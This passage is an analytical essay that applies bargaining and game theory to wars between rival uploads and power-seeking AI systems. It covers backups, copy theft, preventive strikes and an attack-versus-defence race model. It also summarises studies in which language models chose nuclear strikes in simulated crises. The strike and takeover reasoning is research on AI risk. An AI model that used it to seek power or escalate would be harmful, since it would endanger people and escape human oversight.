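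Near-copies tend to make the same choice in the same situation. In the original prisoner's dilemma, peace was worth 3 to each side, mutual attack 1, attacking alone 4, and being attacked without attacking 0. Suppose that B matches A's choice with probability *c*, whichever choice A makes. A's expected payoff is then 3*c* if it waits and *c* + 4(1 − *c*), or 4 − 3*c*, if it attacks. Waiting is better when *c* is above two thirds, even though attacking was the dominant strategy when the rivals chose independently.

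Whether A should reason this way is disputed. The calculation treats A's choice as evidence of what B will choose, even though it doesn't cause B's choice. On the standard causal view, A should attack, because attacking is better for it whatever B does. Oesterheld expects uploads to take evidential reasoning more seriously than humans do, since they would often deal with recent copies of themselves, but thinks it may not matter much in practice. Rivals that have spent years working for hostile governments may no longer be similar enough for one's choice to be evidence of the other's.

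A common origin is also dangerous. Bostrom and Shulman point out that exact copies let an experimenter look for psychological weaknesses and perfect an attack that works on a whole clan. If B is a copy of A, A can practice manipulating B on copies of itself. Greater similarity makes it easier for each mind to predict the other's restraint, but also to prepare to defeat the other.

### Hidden backups

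Backups can also protect the victim. Suppose that B hides 20 of them, and that A has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that A destroys them all is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, so B's mind has about an 88 percent chance of surviving. This raises *S*, because B would probably survive a surprise attack, and it gives B less reason to strike first out of fear.

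The 12 percent figure depends heavily on each backup's survival being independent of the others'. Bostrom and Shulman expect that cyberattacks may favour "one-to-many assaults", in which one flaw in shared software or infrastructure exposes many targets at once. If A has a 30 percent chance of stealing the list of hiding places, its chance of destroying all 20 backups rises from 12 to about 39 percent. Adding more backups to the same list would not bring that chance below 30 percent.

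A copy can survive an attack without being able to retaliate. A backup on a disk in a mineshaft, for example, can't launch anything until someone runs it. Suppose that only four of the 20 sites have working computers and weapons. The chance that at least one of these four survives is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 percent. That is just short of the roughly 35 percent needed in the earlier example for peace between the two superintelligences to withstand small errors in their estimates. A fifth armed site would raise the chance to 41 percent.

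Armed sites are harder to hide than stored backups. In most of Sandberg's simulations, the first emulation uses far more energy than a biological brain, and in some it would need more than the world's current electricity production. A site that draws that much power is likely to attract attention. A stored backup uses almost no power, but updating it requires regular deliveries of data, which an enemy might trace. If B updates its backup less often, the backup is harder to find, but B loses more of its life in an attack.

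Hanson expects most uploads to live in a few dense cities, because fast minds would notice the delay in signals from far away. Uploads running at 1,000 times human speed would have to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that a few big bombs could then knock out the entire population. Backups elsewhere might survive, but most of the machines that could run them would be gone.

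A's backups protect A too, so A risks less by attacking. Suppose a strike has a 12 percent chance of disarming the enemy, retaliation does 100 in damage, and A loses 10 whether or not the strike succeeds. By the formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the strike is then worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than about 800. If A's backups reduce the damage from retaliation to 20, a prize of about 230 is enough. Backups on both sides therefore help prevent a strike only if retaliation can still destroy something the attacker can't restore from a file, such as its factories.

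Each backup gives thieves another chance to steal a copy. If a thief has a 1 percent chance of getting into each of 20 sites, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is 18 percent. Hanson expects most uploads to fear mind theft because it could lead to torture, slavery or the exposure of their secrets. If A stole a copy of its rival B, A could question the copy about B's plans, or put it in a simulated crisis to see when it attacks. The results might reassure A that B is peaceful, or show A how to defeat B.

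### Computing power as loot

An attacker that hacks or replaces a population of digital minds can leave the hardware intact, take over its production, and use the machines to run copies of itself. Conquerors in the past have usually damaged what they wanted to own. Massacring a human population, as Bostrom and Shulman note, destroys the country's production.

Suppose A's own computers are worth 100 to it and trade with B adds 10, so peace is worth 110. An attack ends the trade and loses A another 5, which leaves it with 95 if it destroys B's computers. If B's computers would also be worth 100 to A, and A captures a share *k* of them instead of destroying them, the attack is worth 95 + 100*k*. Once *k* is above 15 percent, A does better by attacking than by keeping the peace. A modest amount of theft therefore turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, as long as each side would rather fight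 than sit still under attack.

This is the main reason Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) put so much weight on computer security in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* They think emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between states if owners can't enforce property rights in computing time.

Theft can also make peace less valuable. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that much of a state's wealth might consist of the skills of its trained minds, which a thief could copy all at once. The state would keep the minds but lose the income from being the only one to offer their skills. A rival that expects to lose its wealth this way has less to lose by fighting, because its *W* has fallen.

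Eckersley and Sandberg's advice on secrecy also depends on whether the computers that run emulations can be kept secure. If they can, the two think publishing the technology openly would make it safer. If insecurity is deep and unavoidable, openness may be more dangerous. One plausible reason is that openness lets many groups make uploads, which prevents any one of them from getting far ahead but also gives thieves something to run on stolen machines. Eckersley and Sandberg see some reason to think security is achievable, and tentatively recommend open research and free software.

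They also argue that the danger depends on the order in which the parts of the technology arrive. They think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They are less confident in suggesting that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the initial population of emulations would be larger. This might make it harder for one upload and its copies to take control at the start, though it would help little if all the emulations came from the same scan.

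Sandberg's simulations suggest that the order in which computing power, scanning and neuroscience become good enough for emulation could matter a lot. If computing power comes last, experiments on smaller animal brains give plenty of warning. If neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough may surprise people who had stopped paying attention. When scanning or neuroscience comes last, a million dollars buys at least several billion emulations in the most extreme quarter of cases, although Sandberg is unsure how plausible these are. A first mover with that many copies might overwhelm a rival that had not yet made any.

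The simulations also complicate the advice that sooner is safer. Cases in which scanning or neuroscience is last tend to come earlier than those in which computing power is last, so an early arrival doesn't guarantee that computing power will be the bottleneck. The model also can't be used to tell which part is likely to be last, because computing power is last in 56 percent of runs but in only 32 percent when Sandberg uses an older set of data on computer performance.

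### Speed and warning

Hanson expects uploads typically to run about 1,000 times faster than humans, which is fast enough to do a month's planning in 43 minutes. A rival that thinks at human speed could lose a network war while still discussing the first alarm. This speed advantage raises *F* for the faster side and lowers *S* for the slower one.

The slower side can partly make up for this by buying speed. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an upload is roughly proportional to its speed, so one upload at 1,000 times human speed costs about as much as 1,000 at human speed. A large power could easily afford a few fast guards. But the guards would have to decide whether an alarm was real before their slower superiors could check it, and each side would be trusting the other's guards not to make a mistake.

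Running faster gives an upload more time to think during a physical attack. To an upload running at 1,000 times human speed, a missile's half-hour flight would seem to last about three weeks. The upload could use that time to check the warning, negotiate, and send copies of itself elsewhere if it has machines to receive them, but its factories and launchers would work no faster. A malicious signal that crosses an ocean in a twentieth of a second would seem to take only 50 seconds, and it is harder to detect in advance. Fast minds are therefore most exposed to attacks through their own networks.

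Bostrom and Shulman worry that, over the longer term, a person would have to live through an implausible number of wars, revolutions and seizures of property if these keep happening at their historical rate but on digital timescales. For example, a country that suffers one upheaval every 50 years would suffer one every 18 days if its history ran 1,000 times faster. Some causes of war, such as quarrels and changes of leadership, would probably speed up with thought, but those that depend on physical processes, such as building weapons, may speed up much less.

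The temperament of uploads might offset some of this. Hanson expects most of them to have a subjective age of 50 or more, and older people tend to support war less. But he also expects them to be poor, which suggests they would support it more.

### Attacks whose author is unknown

With five armed sites, B had a 41 percent chance of being able to hit back. If it can identify the attacker only 80 percent of the time, its chance of hitting back at the right target falls to 33 percent, again below the 35 percent needed for peace. Bostrom and Shulman say that victims can sometimes trace cyberattacks today and that nobody knows whether this will become easier or harder. If it becomes harder, they expect less stability.

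Copying creates new ways to mislead the victim. An attacker could work from computers stolen from a third party, or run a stolen copy of another upload so that the attack showed that upload's habits. Even if the victim identifies the attacker correctly, it may not have a target, because the members of a superorganism can live in many countries. Bostrom and Shulman note that this could protect the superorganism from the actions of any single state. To destroy it, the victim would have to attack the neutral countries that housed its members.

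### What depends on computer security

Most of these properties can make a first strike either more or less attractive, depending on how well the rivals can protect their computers. The table shows the main effect in each case.

| Property | If computers are secure | If attackers can usually break in |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden backups | Raise *S*, and lower *F* if they have hardware and weapons | Offer less protection, since one breach may expose them all |
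| Valuable computers | Give little reason to attack, since the attacker can't capture them intact | Raise *F*, since the attacker can run its own copies on them |
| Speed | Gives defenders more time to think about physical attacks | Raises *F* for the faster side, which can win before the other reacts |
| Hard-to-trace attacks | Matter less, because fewer attacks succeed | Raise *F*, because the attacker may escape punishment |
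| Indifference to lost copies | Raises *F* for a rival that wants more than it has | Raises *F* further, because captured machines speed up recovery |

Unlike the other factors, indifference to lost copies encourages attack in both columns. Good security doesn't stop a missile, so a superorganism that wanted its rival's territory could still launch the strike Shulman described. Similarity between the rivals isn't in the table because its effect depends mainly on how they reason about each other's choices.

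Real security will probably fall somewhere between the two columns, which creates another reason to strike. If A finds a flaw in B's defences that B doesn't know about, B may think itself safe. But B could find and repair the flaw at any time, so A can't count on having the same opportunity next month. A could then have a reason to attack at once, even if B is peaceful and isn't growing stronger.

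## Why a growing rival is hard to bargain with

Instead of waiting or attacking, A and B could make a deal. If A thinks it could defeat B and take its computers, B might hand some of them over in return for peace, and both sides would avoid the damage of a war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational states ever fight when they have this option. War is destructive and risky, so under very broad conditions there is some settlement that both sides would prefer to it.

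Suppose A and B are in dispute over computers worth 1 in total. A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would destroy a share *d* of the computers' value. On average, A would get *p*(1 − *d*) from war and B would get (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which add up to 1 − *d*. If they don't fight, they can also share the *d* that war would have destroyed. With *p* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.2, each side expects 0.4 from war, so both do better with any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. If *p* is only 0.3, the range falls to between 0.24 and 0.44, so A gets a worse deal, but both sides can still do better than they would by fighting.

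### Would smarter rivals find the deal?

Fearon's first explanation for war is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reasons to bluff. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.7, while B puts its own at 0.6. With *d* at 0.2, A won't accept less than 0.56 and B won't accept less than 0.48. Together they want 1.04, but there is only 1 to divide. They can't resolve this by telling each other how strong they are, because a weak side would also claim to be strong. Proving strength can also weaken the side that does it. If A is confident because it has found a flaw in B's defences, showing B the flaw would let B repair it.

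Two superintelligences should make fewer honest mistakes about who would win a war, but they would also be better at lying and would still have reason to hide secret weapons. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein considers AI systems of roughly human power in conflict with humanity. He expects the two sides to disagree badly about their chances, because scores on AI tests don't translate into odds of victory and because humans and AIs may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Two uploads would both reason in a human way, so they should interpret the evidence more similarly, but they would still have no record of earlier wars between uploads to learn from.

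Another possible explanation is that the rivals want something they can't divide. The two superintelligences in the earlier example had aims so opposed that only one could prevail. Yet even they could toss a coin for the whole prize. If each had an even chance of winning a war, a coin toss would give them the same odds and leave the winner an undamaged world. But the loser would still have its weapons and might refuse to accept the result, which is why Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, treats indivisible stakes as a commitment problem. Copying also makes some things easier to share, since two uploads that both want a skilled mind's services can each run a copy of that mind.

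The remaining obstacle is commitment. A and B may both prefer some deal to war, but B would break it later, and A knows this. Neither side is making a mistake that more intelligence would correct, and better foresight only makes A more certain that B will break the deal. Intelligence helps only if it gives the rivals a way to make binding commitments, for instance by reading each other's code.

### A promise B won't keep

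Suppose the computers yield 1 in each of two periods, today and tomorrow. A would win a war today with probability 0.7, but B is growing, so A's chance will fall to 0.2 by tomorrow. Whoever wins a war today keeps the computers in both periods, less the share *d* that the war destroys.

With *d* at 0.1, war today is worth 2 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 1.26, to A. B can offer A at most the whole of today's prize, which is worth 1. Tomorrow A could get only 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18, by fighting, so B will have no reason to give it more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.18 to A, which is less than 1.26, so A strikes today.

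B expects only 0.54 from the war, so it would rather give A 1.3 over the two periods and keep 0.7. But B has only 1 to hand over today, and A won't believe a promise to hand over the other 0.3 tomorrow. Powell describes the same difficulty, writing that if power shifts far and fast enough, "the once-weak bargainer is certain to want to renege". A has reason to doubt the promise even if B isn't hostile and has no plan to attack, because B only has to bargain tomorrow as hard as its new strength allows.

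If the war would destroy 20 percent of the prize instead of 10, war is worth 1.12 to A and peace up to 1.16, so A accepts the offer. In general, if *p*₁ is A's chance of winning today and *p*₂ its chance tomorrow, A strikes when

(2*p*₁ − *p*₂)(1 − *d*) > 1.

With chances of 0.7 and 0.2, the dividing line is at *d* = 1/6. Peace also holds if the shift in power is smaller, because B will still have to treat A well tomorrow.

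| Share the war destroys | A's chance today | A's chance tomorrow | War today | Best peaceful offer | A's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.26 | 1.18 | Strike |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.12 | 1.16 | Keep the peace |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.26 | 1.45 | Keep the peace |

The result doesn't require exactly two periods. In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) derived a general condition under which large, rapid changes in relative power make a wasteful outcome unavoidable, even when neither side has secrets.

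### When a rival can multiply in weeks

Such a shift could happen quickly if, as Hanson estimates, an economy of uploads would double every few weeks. Suppose, crudely, that each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the computers, and that A starts with 7 units and B with 3. If A doesn't grow and B doubles every three weeks, A's chance falls from 0.7 to 0.2 in about ten weeks. A country whose economy grew by 5 percent a year would need about 46 years to shift the odds that far against a neighbour whose economy didn't grow.

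A would normally be growing too, and if both sides grow at the same rate, power doesn't shift. But small differences in growth rate add up quickly when doubling times are this short. If A doubles every four weeks and B every three, A's chance falls to 0.2 in about 39 weeks.

A long future makes the problem worse. Suppose "tomorrow" lasts ten periods instead of one, and A's chance of winning stays at 0.2 throughout. Even if war destroys half of the prize, a war today is worth 3.85 to A, while peace is worth at most 2. A would strike unless war destroyed more than about 82 percent of the prize. B can pay A only out of what the computers earn during the changeover, and for minds that might last centuries, ten weeks' earnings are very little compensation for a permanent loss of power.

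Fast thinking wouldn't solve this. The rivals could split the ten weeks into thousands of rounds of negotiation, but in each round B could hand over only what the computers earned in that round. Goldstein cites Fearon's argument that rational rivals may still be able to reach a bargain when power shifts continuously. He thinks the sudden jumps in ability seen in some AI systems may be among the most dangerous shifts. But even a smooth change can be too fast for B's payments to keep up with what A is losing. A fast change also leaves A less time to find allies or build up its own strength.

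B could instead give A some of its power. Suppose B transfers enough computers today to keep A's chance of winning tomorrow at 0.4. Peace can then be worth as much as 1.36 to A, which is more than war is worth, and B keeps at least 0.64, which is more than the 0.54 it expects from fighting. The deal holds only if B doesn't grow back, so B would also have to limit its copying in a way that A could check. And if B hands over too much, A becomes the growing rival.

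Goldstein thinks any bargain over an AI's right to improve itself has this problem, because a compromise that allows some improvement also allows some shift in power. Fearon earlier noted the same problem with strategic territory such as the Golan Heights, which makes whoever holds it stronger in the next dispute.

If no deal is possible, B can work out that A has a reason to attack. B's expected 0.54 assumes a 0.3 chance of winning a war today. If striking first would raise that chance to 0.4, B would expect 0.72, so it should attack before A does. A's motive for a preventive strike gives B a motive for a preemptive one, even though B would otherwise have been content to wait and grow.

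Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that this theory doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The two-period example assumes that it does, by treating the loser as finished for good, but an upload with hidden backups might return. Suppose a defeated B might return at full strength tomorrow, which would leave A with the same 0.18 as in peace. If the chance of that is above about 16 percent, A does better to accept B's offer today. Giving A the same chance of returning after a defeat raises that threshold only to about 18 percent. A backup can therefore discourage a preventive war even if it can't retaliate, provided it could find enough hardware to rebuild in time.

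### Keeping a war limited

How much a war destroys depends partly on whether the two sides limit how they fight. Goldstein treats this as a separate stag hunt. If both sides fight a limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both fight a total war, each gets 0.1. If only one side limits itself, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. By the threshold formula, each side should limit itself only if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do the same.

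Human enemies have often limited their fighting without signing anything, by settling on lines that both can recognise. Schelling's examples include shorelines and the distinction between nuclear and other weapons. Goldstein argues that such lines tend to work when each side has something similar for the other to spare. Humans have civilians and cities, but an AI may have neither, and its computers may be in the middle of a human city. Two groups of uploads would be more alike, and might, for example, agree to leave stored backups alone, as armies are supposed to leave civilians alone. Humans who lived near the computers would have less protection, unless both sides cared about them.

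Rivals that could rely on each other to fight with restraint would do less damage in a war, but they would also have more reason to start one. In the two-period example, A attacks if the war will destroy 10 percent of the prize and holds back if it will destroy 20 percent.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

Most work on this question concerns states racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They think a state would be more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

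The research organisation RAND also published the study. In *Import AI 430*, a newsletter about AI research, Clark quotes the four variables in its framework: the kind of shift in power that a state expects, how well a preventive attack would work, how much the attacker would lose by it, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. In the two-period example, the first three correspond roughly to the fall from 0.7 to 0.2, the 0.7 itself, and *d*. The fourth has no counterpart, because the example assumes that B will use its strength against A. A state that trusts its rival, or trades profitably with it, might expect better treatment.

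The RAND study finds that the danger is greatest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Uploads that double in number every few weeks would closely fit that description, so the low overall estimate may not apply to them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which is another reason to doubt that states will attack. Rival uploads would be very unlikely to dismiss each other in this way.

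RAND suggests spreading data centres out, hardening them and building spares to make an attack less attractive. These measures could matter a great deal in a close case. If they cut A's chance of winning today from 0.7 to 0.6, war would be worth 1.08 to A, less than the 1.18 it could get in peace.

Fearon himself doubts that AGI would shift power enough to matter between nuclear-armed states. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and others, he argues that AGI won't produce a first strike that reliably disarms a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence against its missiles. An attacker couldn't test such a complex operation in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even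 a state with a huge economic and military lead therefore couldn't safely invade a nuclear rival.

If Fearon is right, an all-out war might well destroy more than the 82 percent needed to deter A in the long-future example. The argument is weaker for Shulman's superorganism, for which *d* mainly measures the loss of factories and computers.

In the same collection, Karl Mueller warns that a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could still prompt an attack. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how strong anyone else is, and that a faster, more open race might be safer. Brundage disagrees and thinks speed is dangerous, partly because states and companies will cut corners on safety. In Fearon's terms, Kreps is mainly worried about private information. Openness would help with that, but it wouldn't make B's promises about its future behavior more believable, and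 faster growth would make them less believable.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) reports that estimates of the risk of preventive war vary widely, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. It proposes that the United States show restraint to reassure its adversaries, who might not attack if they were more confident that they wouldn't be "trampled". In the two-period example, B's restraint would have to be hard to reverse, because A already knows that B is behaving well today and worries about how B will behave later.

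### Language models in simulated crises

There are no uploads to test, but researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary states. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games, 329 turns in all, as leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match what it had announced. The available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

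In every game between a rising power and a declining one, Payne found arguments for acting before the balance shifted. However, Claude's reasoning cites an instruction in the scenario that the opportunity "may not come again". The games therefore show that these models readily argue for a preventive strike when the scenario suggests it, which is weaker evidence than if they had raised the idea unprompted.

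The models were also poor at making deals. They had eight ways to concede, from a minimal gesture to surrender, and never used any. When one side took nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. But the games had victory conditions and every game produced a winner, so the models may have had little reason to accept a settlement that left both sides better off.

All-out nuclear war happened three times in Payne's games. Gemini chose it once, in a scenario about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because a rule meant to imitate accidents occasionally replaced a player's action with a more extreme one. Both games had deadlines, and GPT-5.2 had already chosen very aggressive moves in them. It escalated much more readily when there was a deadline, and won 75 percent of those games while losing all the others. Payne couldn't fully separate the effect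 of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with.

Each model also played one game against a copy of itself. In a scenario with a rising power, the game between two Claudes reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and was over by the seventh. GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns in a dispute about an alliance, and neither side used a nuclear weapon. One game per model, in different scenarios, is weak evidence about copies in general, but similarity was clearly not enough to keep the two Claudes at peace.

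*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a much simpler game in which neither side grows. In each round, two models choose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. The payoffs are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, but the models don't know how many rounds there will be, so peace may be worth preserving. Four models played 320 games under four sets of rules.

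| Rules | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Three players, unknown length | 81% |
| Two players, known to last ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players, unknown length, with public messages | 42.5% |

Under the basic rules, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first round. GPT-5 often reasoned that attacking was the only way to be sure of avoiding the worst outcome, while Sonnet never attacked. When the models knew there would be ten rounds, many argued that both sides would attack in the last one, so there was no reason to hold back in the ninth, and so on back to the first. Letting the models exchange messages made war less common, even though the messages weren't binding. When the game has no known end, talking can help the players settle on peace even if the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma.

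*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) removed fear from the problem by having nine models each advise a nuclear-armed country on whether to destroy a rival that couldn't retaliate. In one version the country was already certain to win, so a strike would gain it nothing except the removal of all doubt. GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 English-language runs of this version, and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. The prompt presented the decision as a move in an academic game, stated that the model's leaders expected it to win, and didn't mention civilians, so it's hard to know how many of the models would have launched if the victims had seemed real.

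*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, found much more restraint. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to questions on nuclear policy, with real countries as the decision-makers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent. These were single multiple-choice questions, with no opponent and no winner, which may explain much of the difference from Payne's games.

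The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues put the same crisis question to the same model five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 percent of cases. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. In another experiment, *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), language models escalated much less when the prompt drew attention to norms. These results don't establish that any of the models has a fixed tendency toward war or peace, and stronger models have since overtaken all of them.

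None of the experiments varied one side's growth rate while keeping everything else the same, so they don't directly test the two-period argument. Language models also aren't much like uploads. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. An upload of an ordinary person would presumably feel that fear, unless someone had edited it out.

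## How a head start affects the choice between attack and defence

In the two-period example, A had a reason to attack because B would be stronger tomorrow. Even if A expects to stay ahead for good, it may have a reason to attack early, because B's defences are not ready yet. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a race between the first system's attack and the second system's defence, to find out whether it would leave one survivor or several. The paper seems to have remained a draft. The Center for AI Safety's fellowship page *Cameron Kirk-Giannini* lists a companion paper as published but names no journal for this one.

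The model's players are AI systems that seek power and plan strategically. They need not be superintelligent when the fighting starts, and the same arithmetic could also apply to uploads.

### When the leader's attack succeeds

Suppose system A is created before system B. Each goes through a takeoff, the period from its creation until it is acting on its own and can plan an attack or a defence. The lag is the time between the starts of their takeoffs. Attack time is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack, and defence time is how long it needs to plan and set up a defence. An attack permanently disables a rival unless the rival has completed its defence, in which case the attack always fails.

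A's attack lands after takeoff time plus attack time. B's defence is ready after the lag, plus takeoff time, plus defence time. Takeoff takes equally long for both, so it cancels out, and A wins if

attack time < lag + defence time.

B therefore has to be faster than A to make up the lag. If defence takes longer than attack, A wins however small its lead.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which an attack takes 100 days to prepare, a defence takes 50, and B starts 51 days after A, so A's attack is ready one day before B's defence. (They don't specify units, so days are an assumption.) If scarce resources make both attack and defence take 50% longer, A's attack is ready on day 150, but B's defence is ready on day 126. Limiting the systems' access to computers could therefore protect the one that is behind.

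The same arithmetic works against B if the rivals are fast uploads. Suppose attack takes 30 days, defence takes 3, and the lag is 15, so B is safe with 12 days to spare. If both sides work twice as fast but the lag stays the same, the attack lands after 15 days and B's defence is ready only after 16.5, so A wins.

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that the shape of the takeoff matters too. If a project has a six-month lead and the takeoff consists of nine slow months followed by three fast ones, the leader finishes three months before its follower reaches the fast part. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that this makes no difference in their model, where an attack depends only on whether the defence is finished, not on how much stronger the attacker is. They accept that takeoff would matter if relative strength did. Relative strength probably would matter, since a defence built by a weak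 system is unlikely to hold against a far stronger one.

### Two numerical cases

Nobody knows these durations, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each as a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation (SD), which measures how uncertain the estimate is.

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance that A's attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (SD 3) | 6 (SD 1) | 3 (SD 1) | Almost 100% |
| 15 (SD 3) | 30 (SD 3) | 3 (SD 1) | About 0.3% |

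A's margin is the lag plus defence time minus attack time. In the first case it averages 57 days, with a standard deviation of √(9 + 1 + 1), or about 3.3 days, so a negative margin is practically impossible. In the second case it averages −12 days, with a standard deviation of √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4 days. A positive margin would have to be more than 2.7 standard deviations above that average, which happens about 3 times in 1,000.

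These results are extreme largely because the standard deviations are small. Probably no one could estimate the gap between two secret projects to within a few days. If the standard deviation of the lag in the second case were 15 instead of 3, A's chance would rise from 0.3 percent to about 22 percent.

Both cases also assume that defence is quicker than attack. Elsewhere in the paper, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally argue that defence is fairly likely to be slower. If defence took 33 days in the second case, A's attack would land 18 days before B was safe.

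### Whether the leader would want to attack

So far, A has attacked as soon as it could. In the next version of the model, A weighs its chance of winning against what it would gain or lose. Suppose victory is worth 100 to A, a failed attack 60, and leaving B alone 70. If *p* is A's chance of winning, an attack is worth 60 + 40*p*, so A should attack if *p* is above 25 percent.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider an attacker, A, that expects a lag of months, an attack time of days, and a defence time of about half the attack time. They put its chance of victory at 92 percent or more, so with these payoffs it would attack. The chance of victory it needs to justify attacking depends mainly on the penalty for failure. Any chance would be enough if a failed attack were worth 70, the same as leaving B alone, but A would need a 70 percent chance if a failed attack were worth nothing.

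B's decision is easier. Being caught without a defence is a disaster for B, and B loses comparatively little by building one, so B should defend even if it probably won't finish in time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that attackers will nearly always attack and defenders will nearly always defend, unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

### When either side may attack

In another version, each side can attack, defend or get on with its other projects. If A defends, B's attack succeeds only if B's lag plus its attack time is shorter than A's defence time. B's attack fails in both numerical cases, because A's defence is ready after 3 days, while B's attack lands after 66 days in the first case and 45 in the second. B can win only if A neither attacks nor defends.

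Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein rank victory highest, followed by peace without spending resources on defence. A successful defence and a failed attack rank slightly below that, and destruction ranks lowest. They infer that A is unlikely to defend, because the worst result of attacking is about as good as the best result of defending.

In the second case, that inference oddly implies that A prefers attacking to defending, even though its attack has only a 0.3 percent chance of succeeding if B defends. This assumes that a successful defence and a failed attack are both worth 60, and destruction 0. A therefore loses nothing if its attack fails, and it might find B undefended.

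The results change if a failed attack is fatal to A. The table shows A's best choice in the second case, assuming that B defends whenever it doesn't attack.

| Chance that B will attack | If a failed attack is worth 60 | If a failed attack is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Other projects | Other projects |
| 30% | Attack | Defend |
| 70% | Attack | Attack |

With the milder penalty, A attacks if it thinks B is more than about 9 percent likely to attack. With the fatal penalty, A defends if it thinks that chance is between about 14 and 60 percent, and attacks only if the chance is higher. In the first case, the penalty makes no difference because A's attack almost never fails.

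Which ranking is right depends on how B could retaliate. Suppose A's attack fails on day 30 of the second case. B's defence has been ready since day 18. If B started preparing its own attack on day 18, the attack would land on day 48, but A could finish a defence by day 33. If both sides work equally fast and do one thing at a time, A's defence is always ready before B's counterattack, and the gap equals B's lag. This supports Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's ranking as long as B has to plan its retaliation from scratch. The argument fails if B, or the country that houses it, already has missiles that A's defence can't stop.

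Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein take each side's expectations as given and don't check whether they are consistent with the other side's. With the milder penalty in the second case, no fixed pair of choices is stable. If A is sure to attack, B defends. But if B is sure to defend, A does better to work on its other projects, which leaves it undefended. B then attacks, and A does better to attack first. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose partly at random. A attacks 40 percent of the time and otherwise leaves itself undefended, while B attacks 9 percent of the time and otherwise defends. One side then destroys the other in about 9 percent of cases, roughly thirty times the 0.3 percent in the simple model. Most of the extra risk comes from B attacking while A is undefended.

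### Not knowing who is ahead

Rivals that keep their work secret may not know which of them is ahead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that this uncertainty makes each less likely to attack. A system that might be behind has less chance of winning and more reason to fear that an attack is already on its way, so defence becomes more valuable.

Suppose A knows the size of the gap but not who is ahead, and is sure that B will attack. In the second case, A's attack wins if A leads but comes too late if A trails. A defence works either way, because even if A trails, it is safe by day 18, before B's attack lands on day 30. Attacking is therefore worth 100 times A's chance of being ahead, and defending is worth 60, so A should attack only if it is more than 60 percent sure that it leads.

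In the first case, attacking is the better choice for A, however unsure it is of whether it leads. If A trails by 60 days, its defence won't be ready until day 63, but B's attack lands on day 6. Defending saves A only if it leads, and then it could win outright by attacking.

A gap of 60 days would be hard to hide, so rivals that don't know who leads are probably close together. That helps Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument if defence is quicker than attack. But if defence takes 10 days, attack takes 6, and the gap is only 2, even the leader's defence comes too late, because the laggard's attack arrives on day 8. Each side can then protect itself only by striking first.

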